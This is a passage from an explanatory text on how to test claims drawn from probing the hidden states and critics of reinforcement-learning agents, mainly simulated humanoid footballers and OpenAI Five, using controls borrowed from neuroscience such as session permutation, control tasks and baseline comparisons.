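To avoid false detections, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein use a permutation test. A neuron that encodes action values should correlate more strongly with the values from its own session than with values from other sessions, so the researcher accepts a neuron only if its own session's correlation is unusually high compared with the others. On simulated data, this reduced false detections to the level of chance. They then applied the test to earlier recordings from rats' basal ganglia, which include the striatum. The standard analysis had found action values in 32%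 of the neurons, and the permutation test found them in 3.6%.

Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) by reanalysing their own recordings. They confirmed that the usual test produces too many false detections, then applied four stricter tests. Two replaced the animal's behaviour with behaviour from other sessions or from a simulation. The other two replaced the neural activity with artificial activity that drifted in the same way but had random timing. Action-value signals remained above chance in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum.

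They also argued that the permutation test can be too strict. In their experiments, the better option switched sides at the start of each block and the blocks were of similar length, so the action values in one session resembled those in another or were their mirror image. The activity of a genuine action-value neuron would therefore also correlate with values from other sessions, and the test might miss it. The two groups analysed different recordings, so the reply does not support the 32% figure, but it does make it hard to argue that drift explains all the evidence for action values.

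Some laboratories now routinely take this precaution. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* compares its results with simulated sessions because recording probes shift in the tissue, and *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses session permutation. Session permutation is appealing because it assumes only that separate sessions are independent of each other, not that the trials within them are.

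A frozen agent's hidden state carries over from step to step, and its matches have slow trends, so a probe can score above chance even on unrelated labels. A permutation test can check for this. The researcher keeps each match's hidden states in order, attaches the labels from a different match, and refits the probe. After many such reassignments, the score with the real labels should beat nearly all the scores with reassigned labels.

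Splitting by match removes much of the danger, since a coincidence in one match won't help a probe in another, but it doesn't remove regularities that all matches share. Football matches start with the ball in the central part of the pitch, so the ball is rarely beside a goal in the first second. A probe could therefore have some success at predicting "ball close to goal" from a hidden state that encoded only the time since the start. It would have much the same success with labels from another match, which would show that its success didn't depend on information about where the ball was.

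### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how far a probe learns a task for itself, and tried it on a language model. The task they studied was to read a word's part of speech from a model's internal activity. For comparison they made up a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. Every occurrence of "dog" might count as a verb, for example. The model cannot have learned these tags from language, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

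$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the nonlinear probe could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about the model.

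Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Accuracy and selectivity also favored different layers of the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but more selective on the second, apparently because the word is easier to identify from the first.

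That last result points to a difficulty with the method, because control accuracy depends on how clearly the representation encodes the word's identity as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the study's own probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it the least selective by this measure, although the study's other tests had shown it to be the most selective. The study concluded that a representation may contain the information needed to predict tags even when they are assigned at random. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control.

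Another approach is to penalise the probe for its complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs many special cases produces a long message even if it is accurate, and the method does not depend on finding probe settings that happen to be selective. *The Dead Salmons* cites Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing for the more general warning that probes overfit and generalise badly, like any other trained predictor.

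Control tasks don't carry over directly to games. A probe can memorise the random tag given to each word because words recur, whereas no moment of a football match recurs exactly. If a researcher gave each moment its own random label, every probe would score 0.5 on new moments, however powerful it was, so the control couldn't measure a probe's capacity to memorise. The random labels must be assigned to something that many moments share.

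One possible control labels each match by coin flip and gives that label to all its moments. The moments are then split at random into training and test sets, as in the football study. Any score above 0.5 shows that the probe can recognise individual matches and could therefore exploit leakage.

A probe's accuracy should also be compared with what it could achieve from time within the match alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to make a similar comparison in language models. It probed states from successive positions in a model's written reasoning, where the outcome being predicted was more common at early positions than late ones. A probe could therefore do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could detect position. The other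 shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position could help predict them. All 50 of the study's main probes had a higher area under the ROC curve than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

In football, the shuffle would swap labels between matches at the same number of seconds from the start. This would reveal whether a probe relied on the clock. It would also break up the long runs in which a label stays the same, so it could not replace permuting whole matches as a test for drift.

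### Labels that go together

A highly selective probe may be using a different property that usually occurs with the target. A comparison with random labels cannot detect this, because random labels don't correlate with any property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in stating that high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

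In the football example, suppose that a player's hidden state perfectly encodes whether that player is closest to the ball but encodes nothing about anyone else, and that each of the four players is closest a quarter of the time. A probe for "teammate closest" can answer "yes" whenever the player is not closest. It will be right every time the teammate is closest and a third of the time otherwise, because the player is closest in a third of the remaining cases. Its balanced accuracy is $(1 + \tfrac{1}{3})/2 \approx 0.67$.

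This invented player has no information about its teammate, yet the probe scores higher than the 0.62 that Liu and colleagues obtained from raw observations. By their criterion, its hidden state would emphasise whether the teammate is closest. The real score of 0.84 is well above 0.67, so on these assumptions the real players' hidden states must hold something more. A stricter test would use only moments when the player is not closest, to check whether the probe can distinguish the teammate from the opponents. It could also compare moments when the ball is equally far from the player, since a distant ball also makes it more likely that somebody else is nearer.

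In the dispute over action-value neurons, mistaking one encoded variable for another can change the theory of how an animal learns. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that learns which option to choose by directly adjusting its probability of choosing it, without estimating the value of any option. Its simulated neurons encoded that probability. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons, although the animal had no action values to encode.

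The probability of choosing an option rises with that option's value and falls with the other's, so neurons that encode this probability are correlated with both values. But neurons are noisy, and often only one of the two correlations is strong enough to pass the test. The analysis then wrongly treats the other correlation as absent.

To separate the two hypotheses, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein looked for a quantity that they disagree about. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the two action values, the choice probability depends on $Q_1 - Q_2$. The sum $Q_1 + Q_2$ is uncorrelated with this difference as long as the two values vary equally, because

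$$\text{Cov}(Q_1+Q_2,\;Q_1-Q_2) = \text{Var}(Q_1) - \text{Var}(Q_2).$$

A neuron that encodes $Q_1$ should correlate with both the sum and the difference, whereas one that encodes choice probability should correlate only with the difference. In an experiment that mixed the reward conditions at random, requiring both correlations cut false detections among choice-probability neurons to 5%. Shin and colleagues found that many real neurons carried a mixture of these signals rather than just one.

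Each test of this kind rules out only the alternatives someone has thought of. For a football player, these might include its distance to the ball, the direction it is facing and whether it is earning the reward for approaching the ball, all of which tend to change when the teammate reaches the ball first.

### When a low score misleads

Stricter controls also make it easier to miss encoded information. Among simulated neurons that encoded action values, the standard analysis detected 42% and the permutation test detected 29%. Finding nothing with the permutation test in a small sample therefore would not show that action values were absent.

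A linear probe can miss facts, such as dribbling, that the network encodes in a more complicated way. It can also fail because the researcher's labels don't match the categories the network uses. In networks trained on the board game Othello, for instance, linear probes worked far better once researchers labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. There may also be too few examples of rare events to fit a probe well.

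An untrained-network control can be over-interpreted in the same direction. If a probe scores as well on a random network as on the trained one, training did not make the fact decodable. But the fact is still in the trained agent's hidden state, and the agent may have learned to act on it. The football players, for example, get up after falling, which requires detecting the fall, even though a linear probe can read the fall almost perfectly from their raw observations.

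## Decoding the unseen ball and events still to come

For Liu and colleagues' simulated footballers, decoding who is closest to the ball from the hidden state is a poor test of memory, because the simulator gives the agents the ball's position at every step. A stricter test would be to decode something missing from the current observation, such as the position of a ball that is out of sight or an event that hasn't happened yet.

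### What the current observation gives away

Suppose a robot with a camera in its head sees the ball roll past its left foot, then looks up at the goal and loses sight of the ball. If a probe can still locate the ball from the robot's hidden state, the obvious explanation is that the network retains information from earlier images.

But the current observation still contains clues to where the unseen ball is. An opponent at the edge of the image may be running towards it, and its absence from the image rules out the places where the camera is pointing. A probe could also use the robot's own plan. The network might have kept only a decision to turn left, and not the ball's position, but the probe could still guess from that decision that the ball is on the left.

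A researcher can measure what memory adds by comparing a probe trained on the current observation $o_t$ with one trained on both $o_t$ and the hidden state $m_t$. The probe on the observation should be nonlinear, because otherwise any improvement could come from the network's processing of the current image rather than from memory. Even then, the comparison does not distinguish memory of the ball's position from memory of a decision to turn.

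Another approach is to make the current view uninformative. In *Towards mental time travel* (2021), an agent watches objects jump out of three boxes and go back inside, then has to face the other way before it learns which object to find. Because the boxes are identical, the agent can choose correctly only if it remembers what it saw. Agents with an LSTM did not learn the task at all, so a recurrent network does not necessarily retain what it has seen. Agents with a hierarchical memory handled delays of 30 seconds after each object.

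A moving ball demands more than storage. Let $x$ be the ball's position relative to the robot and $v$ its velocity. If the robot moves by $d$ and turns through an angle $\theta$ during a time $\Delta$, the ball's new relative position is

$$x' = R(-\theta)\,(x + v\Delta - d),$$

where $R(-\theta)$ is a rotation that undoes the turn. A ball lying still two metres ahead of the robot is two metres to its right once the robot has turned 90 degrees to the left. An agent that stored only the last coordinates it saw would be wrong as soon as it turned, so those coordinates make a useful baseline for a claim about tracking.

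### A ball outside the camera's view

Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play one-against-one soccer with humanoid robots 51 centimetres tall. The policy receives readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors and a 40-by-30-pixel camera image. It gets no reward for looking for the ball. During training, the critic receives the true positions of the ball and the opponent, but the policy has to work from the images and what its LSTM has retained.

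The researchers then froze the policy and trained linear layers on its internal features to predict where the ball, the opponent and the agent itself were. Instead of a single point, these probes produce a mixture of bell-shaped distributions,

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

with weights $\pi_k$, centres $\mu_k$ and spreads $\Sigma_k$. This lets a probe express that the ball is either behind the robot on the left or behind it on the right, which a single average position would misrepresent. Drawn as a heatmap over the pitch, the prediction is broad when the features leave the position uncertain and shrinks to a point when they settle it.

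In the sequences that Tirumala and colleagues show, the heatmaps narrow once the robot finds the ball and continue to track it after a kick sends it out of view. The probes also locate the robot after landmarks such as the goal leave the image, but they are less accurate for the opponent. Results are similar in a sequence from a real robot, though the predictions are slightly less accurate.

These results are suggestive, but they consist of example heatmaps, with no average error and no comparison with a probe on the current image. In the kicked-ball example, the probe could also infer roughly where the ball went from the robot's posture and direction of movement, since the robot has just kicked it. A better test would be to push the ball sideways in the simulator while the robot is looking elsewhere. If the probe relies on memory, its prediction should continue along the ball's old path.

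Two behavioural measurements add a little evidence. When only its head joints could move, the agent kept a moving ball in view over 16 episodes of 100 steps (2.5 seconds) each. This mostly shows that it can follow a ball it can see. In a turning test, the ball started behind the agent in the opposite corner of the pitch, and the agent turned at 2.78 radians per second, compared with 3.17 for an agent given the ball's position. The researchers attribute the difference to the camera-based agent not knowing in advance that it must turn all the way round.

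In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.2-metre robot whose policy receives noisy detections of the ball instead of images. A network compresses the last second of observations into 64 numbers. During training, a decoder had to reconstruct the ball's true position from those numbers, so the researchers explicitly trained the network to track the ball. In the last second before a kick, the decoder's error was 0.186 metres, compared with 0.344 metres for the raw detections.

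They also trained a policy without the decoder and fitted one afterwards, which amounts to probing the policy. The decoder's estimates stayed at the noise level, so learning to play had not by itself produced an accessible estimate of the ball's position that was better than the detections. This doesn't contradict the heatmaps, because an error of a third of a metre could still look accurate on Tirumala and colleagues' five-by-four-metre pitch.

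In simulation, Wang and colleagues also switched off the ball detections shortly before the kick, running 8,192 trials for each gap length. With gaps of up to 0.3 seconds, the robot still kicked the ball in more than 90% of trials and scored in more than half. With longer gaps, it missed the ball in about 40% of trials. On the real robot, a gap of about 0.6 seconds made it stop chasing the ball and turn on the spot to search for it. The researchers infer that the policy has a short-term memory, and it certainly does, since its input includes the past second. But near the ball the robot's gait cycle lasts only 0.3 to 0.4 seconds and the kick is part of the last step, so a robot that simply finished a movement it had already started would also kick the ball despite the shorter gaps.

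Their decoder also illustrates inference from present clues. While the robot searches, the decoded ball position tends to lie in parts of the pitch that the robot has not yet scanned. Once the ball has been out of view for more than a second, the policy's input contains no sighting of it, so the estimate must come from where the robot is, where it has just looked and where the ball usually is.

More recent work still trains for tracking directly. *DAVIS* (2026), a humanoid football system that uses only a depth camera, penalises the robot when the ball has been out of view for more than half a second and trains extra outputs to predict the positions of the ball and obstacles. Its ability to find a lost ball therefore doesn't show that tracking emerges from playing football alone.

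### Future events in football matches

A probe for a future event needs labels from later in the game, like some of those in the Capture the Flag study, because the event does not appear in any observation so far. Liu and colleagues drew on research that links human athletes' performance to their ability to predict how a game will develop. They asked whether the same holds for their agents, and found that later features of the game are easier to predict from the hidden states of stronger players.

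They measured strength by Elo rating. They chose five agents rated between 800 and 1250 from the population that contained their best agent. On the usual Elo scale, a 450-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 93%, counting a draw as half a win. They averaged each agent's prediction accuracy over all the features in their table and fitted a line against Elo. They then compared four training methods, taking the top three of 16 agents from each after 40 billion steps. Accuracy rose with Elo in both comparisons, and they repeated the analysis for several prediction horizons.

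Both samples are small. With five independent agents, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Agents from one population are also not independent, because training replaces weak agents with copies of others.

The 12 agents compared across training methods belong to four groups that play very different football. Players trained without the solo drills either rolled along the ground or fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. Players that had the drills but were rewarded only for goals could not get up after a fall. Prediction accuracy could differ between these groups for many reasons besides the players' ability to anticipate events.

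There is also a simpler way to get a future label right, which is to repeat the present one. Suppose the ball spends equal time in each half and crosses the halfway line at random, once every four seconds on average. It will be in the same half one second later with probability

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + e^{-2 \times 0.25 \times 1}\big) \approx 0.80.$$

Suppose a probe decodes which half the ball is in with probability $a$, and the ball is in the same half one second later with probability $s$. If the probe repeats its answer as a prediction for one second later, it is right with probability $as + (1-a)(1-s)$. With $s = 0.80$ and $a = 0.80$, the football probe's score for this feature, the result is 0.68. For a stronger agent with $a = 0.90$, it is 0.74. The probe predicts the future more accurately for the stronger agent, although neither agent's hidden state needs to contain anything beyond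 where the ball is now.

A fair baseline would be a probe that receives only the true present labels, fitted separately at each horizon (how far ahead it predicts). The horizon matters because a probe can beat a baseline at short distances but not at longer ones. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) probed language models for words several places ahead in ordinary text and compared the results with guesses based on word frequency. Accuracy fell with distance, and by eight tokens (words or pieces of words) ahead it was no longer clearly above those guesses in any of three models.

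Probes on an agent's internal state also need to be compared with probes on the current observation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes on its internal state predicted its moves up to ten steps ahead, but only slightly better than probes on the observation. The paper's explanation is that the agent represents the paths it plans to take, but a probe usually cannot tell which of them it will follow next. A probe can therefore do poorly on one kind of future label even when the agent represents a detailed plan in another form. Liu and colleagues report raw-observation scores only for present features, not for future events.

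### OpenAI Five's hidden state

The longest forecasts come from Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to invade each other's base. Matches last about 40 minutes on average. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) studied the OpenAI agent that beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. An LSTM controls each of the agent's characters, and training adjusted the network through only 2.1 seconds of play at a time.

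They trained small nonlinear networks to read the hidden state and predict such things as which buildings would fall and where a character would go. Their label reflects how soon an event will happen. If $x_t$ is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the label is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}.$$

The label equals 1 at the event and shrinks with each step back in time. Steps are about 0.13 seconds apart, so the label is roughly 0.78 at 30 seconds before a tower falls and 0.47 at 90 seconds before. The training data came in 34-second pieces, many of which ended before the event. When that happened, training used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the piece in place of the unseen outcome, much as a critic uses its own estimates to learn about distant rewards.

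Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using a threshold to turn each output into a yes or no. They plot the accuracies over training but state no figures in the text. Accuracy on the team's own targets peaked after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while accuracy on the enemy's targets was still improving at version 56,000. The researchers conclude from the earliest correct predictions that OpenAI Five plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

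The timing of the earliest correct prediction is a lenient measure, because a decoder that always output "yes" would be early for every tower. The curves include the F1 score, which penalises false alarms, but there is no comparison with a decoder trained on the agent's observations. Each character receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game at every step. When a whole team is advancing on a tower, a capable network could probably forecast the attack from those numbers without the agent's memory.

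### Other reasons for accurate forecasts

Stronger agents may simply play more predictable matches. Suppose two footballers' hidden states both perfectly encode which wing they mean to kick towards, but the clumsy one's kicks go to that wing 60% of the time and the skilled one's 90%. A probe for where the ball will go scores 0.6 on the first player and 0.9 on the second. The difference comes entirely from how accurately they kick, since their intentions are equally decodable.

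Event frequencies may also change with an agent's strength. Passes of ten metres or more rose from under a fifth of the footballers' passes after a day of training to about 40% by the end, which gives a probe more examples to learn from. Apart from that, balanced accuracy does not rise just because an event is more common, but F1 does. For a decoder that catches 80% of events and raises false alarms on 5% of the other moments, F1 is 0.58 if the event occupies 5% of moments and 0.80 if it occupies 20%. An equally good decoder could therefore get a higher F1 score on an agent that destroys more buildings.

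An agent's plan can also reveal an outcome that the agent does not represent separately. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives a likely example. Probes could estimate the agent's expected future reward from its internal state, but the paper suggests that they may have been counting the squares the agent was going to step on, which almost fully determines that reward. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) found that the plans of agents built to plan explicitly were significantly more useful for prediction than the neuron activations of other agents.

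*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's main account of the system, describes a moment in the Dota final when two characters attacked a tower and the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. Human opponents chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero. Half a minute later, the game's minor computer-controlled units destroyed the tower. The decoders were still right, because their task was to predict whether each character would take part. Their success depended on the characters' own course of action, not on a forecast of whether the tower would fall.

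Events caused by opponents are better evidence of anticipation, since the agent's own plan does not determine them. OpenAI Five's continued improvement on enemy targets is interesting for this reason, although in self-play the enemy is a current or earlier version of the same agent. The football study averages over all features, which hides the distinction between the player's own actions and everyone else's. Separate tests are needed to show whether a hidden state encodes another player's goal.

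### Probing every agent on the same matches

One control deals with both regularity and event frequency. The researcher records a set of matches, feeds the same sequence of observations to every agent, and fits the same kind of probe to each agent's hidden states. The labels and the train-test split are also the same, so no agent can gain an advantage from a more predictable style of play.

A drawback of replaying a match is that each agent's hidden state builds up from observations produced by the recorded player's actions, not its own. The agent may have been about to shoot when the recorded player passes. Its hidden state then contains a plan that nobody carried out, followed by observations that contradict it. For the humanoids, the observations include the joint angles of a body that another policy is moving. After a few seconds, the network may be in a state that it would never reach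 in its own matches, which could explain a low probe score. Replays should at least begin at kick-off, so that each agent's memory starts as it normally would.

OpenAI's researchers did something close to this with predictions of the winner. They replayed the first game against OG through successive versions of a second, separately trained agent. As training progressed, its predicted chances of winning approached those of the agent that had played the game. All versions processed the same events, so differences in playing style cannot explain the trend. But the trend comes from a single game and measures agreement with another agent, not accuracy. Training the win predictor also slightly adjusted the agent's own network, so it was not a purely passive probe.

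A fuller design would record matches from several agents and replay each set through all of them. Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy of a probe on agent $i$'s hidden states during matches that agent $j$ played. As a rough model,

$$A_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \delta\,[i = j],$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ reflects how much agent $i$ encodes, $\beta_j$ how predictable agent $j$'s matches are, and $\delta$ the advantage of processing one's own match, with one's own intentions and a familiar body. If researchers probe each agent only on its own matches, they observe only $A_{11}$, $A_{22}$ and so on, and cannot separate the three effects. Liu and colleagues do not describe using a shared set of matches. Their correlation would support the claim that stronger players anticipate more if $\alpha_i$ rose with Elo, particularly for events that other players cause.

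## Testing whether an agent values a teammate having the ball

A critic's output is already a forecast, so researchers can read it without training a probe. Liu and colleagues did this with their simulated footballers and found that, by the end of training, the critics on average estimate more goals when the ball is travelling towards a teammate. This is the main evidence for the claim that the players understand the value of a teammate having the ball.

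### One output for each reward

The football agents' critic has four outputs, one each for scoring, conceding, running towards the ball and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. The output for reward $\ell$ approximates

$$Q^{\ell}(h_t,a_t) \approx \alpha_\ell\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma_\ell^{\,k}\, r^{\ell}_{t+k}\Big],$$

where the weight $\alpha_\ell$ sets how much the reward counts and $\gamma_\ell$ is that reward's own discount factor. The policy learns from the sum of all four outputs.

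*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) introduced the separate discount factors for an earlier football game with much simpler bodies, each a sphere with two fixed arms. With only one discount factor, an agent that looks far enough ahead to work towards a goal must look just as far ahead for its reward for running at the ball. Separate factors let it treat goals as a long-term aim and the more frequent rewards as short-term ones, which also makes the frequent rewards easier to estimate.

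The sum of the four outputs would be a poor guide to what an agent has learned about passing. Liu and colleagues traced the outputs through one play that ended in a goal, and the output for running towards the ball dominated the total. When the player first kicked the ball, deep in its own half, the output for moving the ball towards goal also contributed significantly. The scoring output became significant only at the second kick, a shot. It rose further after the shot and dropped when the ball went in. Both teammates receive the scoring reward when either scores, so the scoring output should reflect a teammate's possession if that possession leads to goals.

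This output is a discounted count of future goals, multiplied by $\alpha_\ell$, rather than a probability, since play continues after a goal. The weights differ between agents, but that doesn't affect a correlation, because multiplying every estimate by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. A more serious limitation is that goals conceded have their own output. A risky pass out of defence could raise both the chance of scoring and the chance of conceding, and the scoring output would show only the benefit.

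### The staged passing test

In the five-second staged test, the passer has the ball deep in its own half, the receiver is on the left or right wing, and two defenders are in the centre. Exact positions vary slightly between games. The passer and receiver are copies of the same network. Liu and colleagues drew the defenders at random from 13 agents kept out of training, which range from capable players to one that acts randomly and ignores the ball.

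They designed this arrangement so that kicking towards the receiver should be a good idea. They do not report a test of this, such as a count of the goals that follow kicks to each wing.

Their first measure, the probe score, concerns what the passer does:

$$PS = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(v_y)\,\operatorname{sign}(p_y)\big].$$

Here $v_y$ is the ball's sideways velocity when the passer first touches it and moves it forwards, and $p_y$ is the receiver's sideways position at the start. A game scores 1 if the ball goes towards the receiver's side and 0 if it goes towards the other side. It scores 0.5 if a defender reaches the ball first or the passer's first kick goes backwards.

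These neutral games pull the average towards 0.5. If they make up a fraction $u$ of all games, and the passer chooses the receiver's side in a fraction $c$ of the rest, then

$$PS = \tfrac{u}{2} + (1-u)\,c .$$

A score of 0.60 means that the passer chose the receiver's side 60% of the time if no games were neutral, but in 70% of the non-neutral games if half were neutral. Liu and colleagues do not give the number of neutral games. The score also ignores angle and distance, so a kick a few degrees off straight ahead counts as much as one that reaches the receiver's feet.

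The second measure, the pass-value correlation, concerns the critic:

$$PVC = \operatorname{corr}\big(Q^{\text{scoring}}(s_0,a_0),\; I(s_0)\big), \qquad I(s_0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(v_y)=\operatorname{sign}(p_y),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The researchers set the ball moving themselves at the first step $s_0$, so a clumsy kick cannot affect the result. They choose velocities that would take the ball into the area ahead of the passer, on the left or on the right, in one second. They then record the critic's scoring output for actions $a_0$ drawn from the policy, once from the passer's viewpoint and once from the receiver's. A critic that always gives higher estimates to balls on the right gets no advantage, because the receiver is on the left just as often.

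Liu and colleagues also map the estimates onto the pitch, colouring each spot from red to green according to how high the scoring output is when the ball is on its way there. In their example, the receiver is on the right wing, and both players' estimates are higher for that wing than for the left. Unlike a single correlation, a map can show whether the high values surround the receiver or cover the whole wing, but it describes only one arrangement of players.

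### How value and behaviour change during training

For roughly the first ten hours of training, the correlation is negative, meaning the critic's scoring estimate tends to be higher when the ball is heading away from the receiver's side. The passer's behaviour early in training is similar, with the probe score falling below 50%. After six weeks, the correlation is between 0.2 and 0.4 for both passer and receiver, and the probe score is about 60%.

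Liu and colleagues suggest that the players may at first be trying not to obstruct each other. Both teammates often crowded round the ball during the first day. By the end, both were within two metres of the ball in less than 15% of the cases where at least one of them was. Passes of at least five metres made up 6% of touches. Receivers of long passes were also in better positions, according to a measure from football analytics. This measure multiplies the estimated chances that the ball goes to a given spot, that the receiver controls it there and that a shot from there scores.

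The critic's estimates, the passer's kicks and the receiver's positioning all become more cooperative, although the agents get no reward for passing. From these combined changes, Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents understand the benefit of kicking towards a teammate and can act on it. The critic learns from the rewards that follow in play, so the positive correlation suggests that goals had become more common after the ball travelled towards a teammate.

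The changes in value and behaviour are not independent evidence, however. The critic estimates the return from the way the agents currently play, and the policy learns from the critic, so a change in one tends to produce a change in the other. Almost everything about the players also improves over six weeks, so two curves can rise together without any specific link. The order of events is slightly more informative. The correlation stops being negative after about ten hours, whereas the crowding starts to ease only after about 24. This is consistent with the critic changing first and the policy following, although agents can crowd less without passing.

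The early negative correlation may not have been a mistake, because the critic's estimates depend on current play. If two teammates always chase the same ball, they may knock each other over when it comes near them both, so the team may score less often. An accurate critic should then give a lower estimate when the ball is heading for a teammate.

For the same reason, the later positive correlation applies to the partner the agent trained with, which was always a copy of itself. In the 2019 game, Liu and colleagues drew teammates at random from a population of 32 and gave the critic a memory so that it could account for how the other players behaved. The humanoids' critic also has a memory, but the staged test reads its output at the first step, before any player has acted. So the estimate cannot reflect how well this particular receiver turns passes into goals.

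### What a correlation of 0.3 amounts to

Take a correlation of 0.3, the middle of the reported range, and suppose that the ball is heading for the receiver's side in exactly half the cases. Let $M_1$ be the average scoring estimate in those cases, $M_0$ the average in the others, and $s$ the standard deviation of all the estimates together. The label $I$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its covariance with the estimate is $(M_1-M_0)/4$, so

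$$r = \frac{(M_1-M_0)/4}{0.5\,s} = \frac{M_1-M_0}{2s}.$$

With $r = 0.3$, the two averages differ by 0.6 standard deviations. The label accounts for 9% of the variance, which is the square of the correlation. Over the full range of correlations, from 0.2 to 0.4, the difference is 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations and the share of variance is 4% to 16%.

Suppose also that the estimates in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If we pick one case at random from each group, the case where the ball is heading for the receiver's side will have the higher estimate about 67% of the time, which is a clear tendency with many exceptions.

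The critic may still take the teammate into account even though the share of variance is small, because the chance of scoring also depends on how fast the ball is moving and how far forward it is going, and the label includes neither. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the difference in goals, so a difference of 0.6 standard deviations could be a tenth of a goal or a thousandth. In the play that Liu and colleagues traced, the scoring output did not yet contribute significantly when the player kicked from deep in its own half, which is where the staged test puts the passer. If that play was typical, the difference between the wings may be small compared with the other rewards.

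### The ball's direction and possession

The label records which way the ball is going, not who has it or who will get it. A ball heading for the receiver's wing counts as travelling towards the receiver even if a defender will reach it first. Liu and colleagues interpret the result more broadly, as evidence that the players assign a higher value to situations in which the teammate has possession, but the test does not include any such situations.

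The correlation for the receiver is also weaker support for the claim than that for the passer, because the ball is coming towards the receiver itself. A player that never passed and scored all its goals alone would also have reason to value that. Only the passer's estimate is evidence of how much an agent values a teammate getting the ball.

Another difficulty is that some of the imposed ball movements may be rare in matches. To reach a spot 15 metres away in one second, for instance, the ball must average 54 kilometres per hour. In a match, a player has usually just kicked a ball moving that fast, but in the test the passer hasn't. Networks can give unreliable estimates for situations that were rare in training. Since the receiver is equally likely to be on either wing, such errors are more likely to weaken a correlation than to create one, but they make it hard to know whether the same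 correlation would hold in ordinary play. Repeating the calculation with ball movements taken from just after kicks in recorded matches would help to settle this.

### Exchanging a teammate and an opponent

A more direct test of possession would leave the ball where it is and change who is beside it. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, but their simulator and critic would allow it. Suppose the ball is lying still on the right wing, with the passer's teammate a metre away from it and an opponent over on the left wing. The researcher records the passer's scoring estimate, exchanges the teammate and the opponent, and records the estimate again. Each takes over the other's posture and velocity as well as its position, so the only change is which team each body belongs to. The quantity of interest is the average difference over many such scenes:

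$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^{\text{scoring}}(\text{teammate at the ball}) - Q^{\text{scoring}}(\text{opponent at the ball})\,\big].$$

If the critic responds only to where the ball is, or to whether anybody is close to it, $\Delta$ will be zero. If it reflects the value of the teammate having the ball, $\Delta$ will be positive. The output for conceding should also show a greater expected loss when the opponent is at the ball.

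The exchange can create unnatural scenes, because a player that takes an opponent's posture may then face its own goal. To balance this, half the scenes should start with the teammate at the ball and half with the opponent there.

A positive $\Delta$ might only reflect a crude rule that it is good for one's own side to be nearest the ball. To test for something finer, the researcher could compare a free teammate with one who has a defender alongside, or an upright teammate with one who has fallen over. The second comparison is more interesting because a teammate's fall was harder to decode with linear probes from the hidden state than from the raw observations, which suggested that it was less important to the agent. If the critic's estimate dropped sharply when the teammate at the ball was on the ground, that would be evidence that the estimate depends on whether the teammate has fallen.

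### What the policy and the critic share

Even if the critic values a teammate's possession, the policy may not contain that information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy and the critic are separate networks in some systems, while in others they share most of a network and have separate final layers. If they share layers, the information the critic uses is at least available to the policy.

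In their appendix on the football agents' architecture, Liu and colleagues describe one design for processing the scene, but do not say whether the policy and the critic share a single copy of it. Elsewhere, they list the policy's and the critic's parameters separately, which suggests that the two networks have the same design but share no weights.

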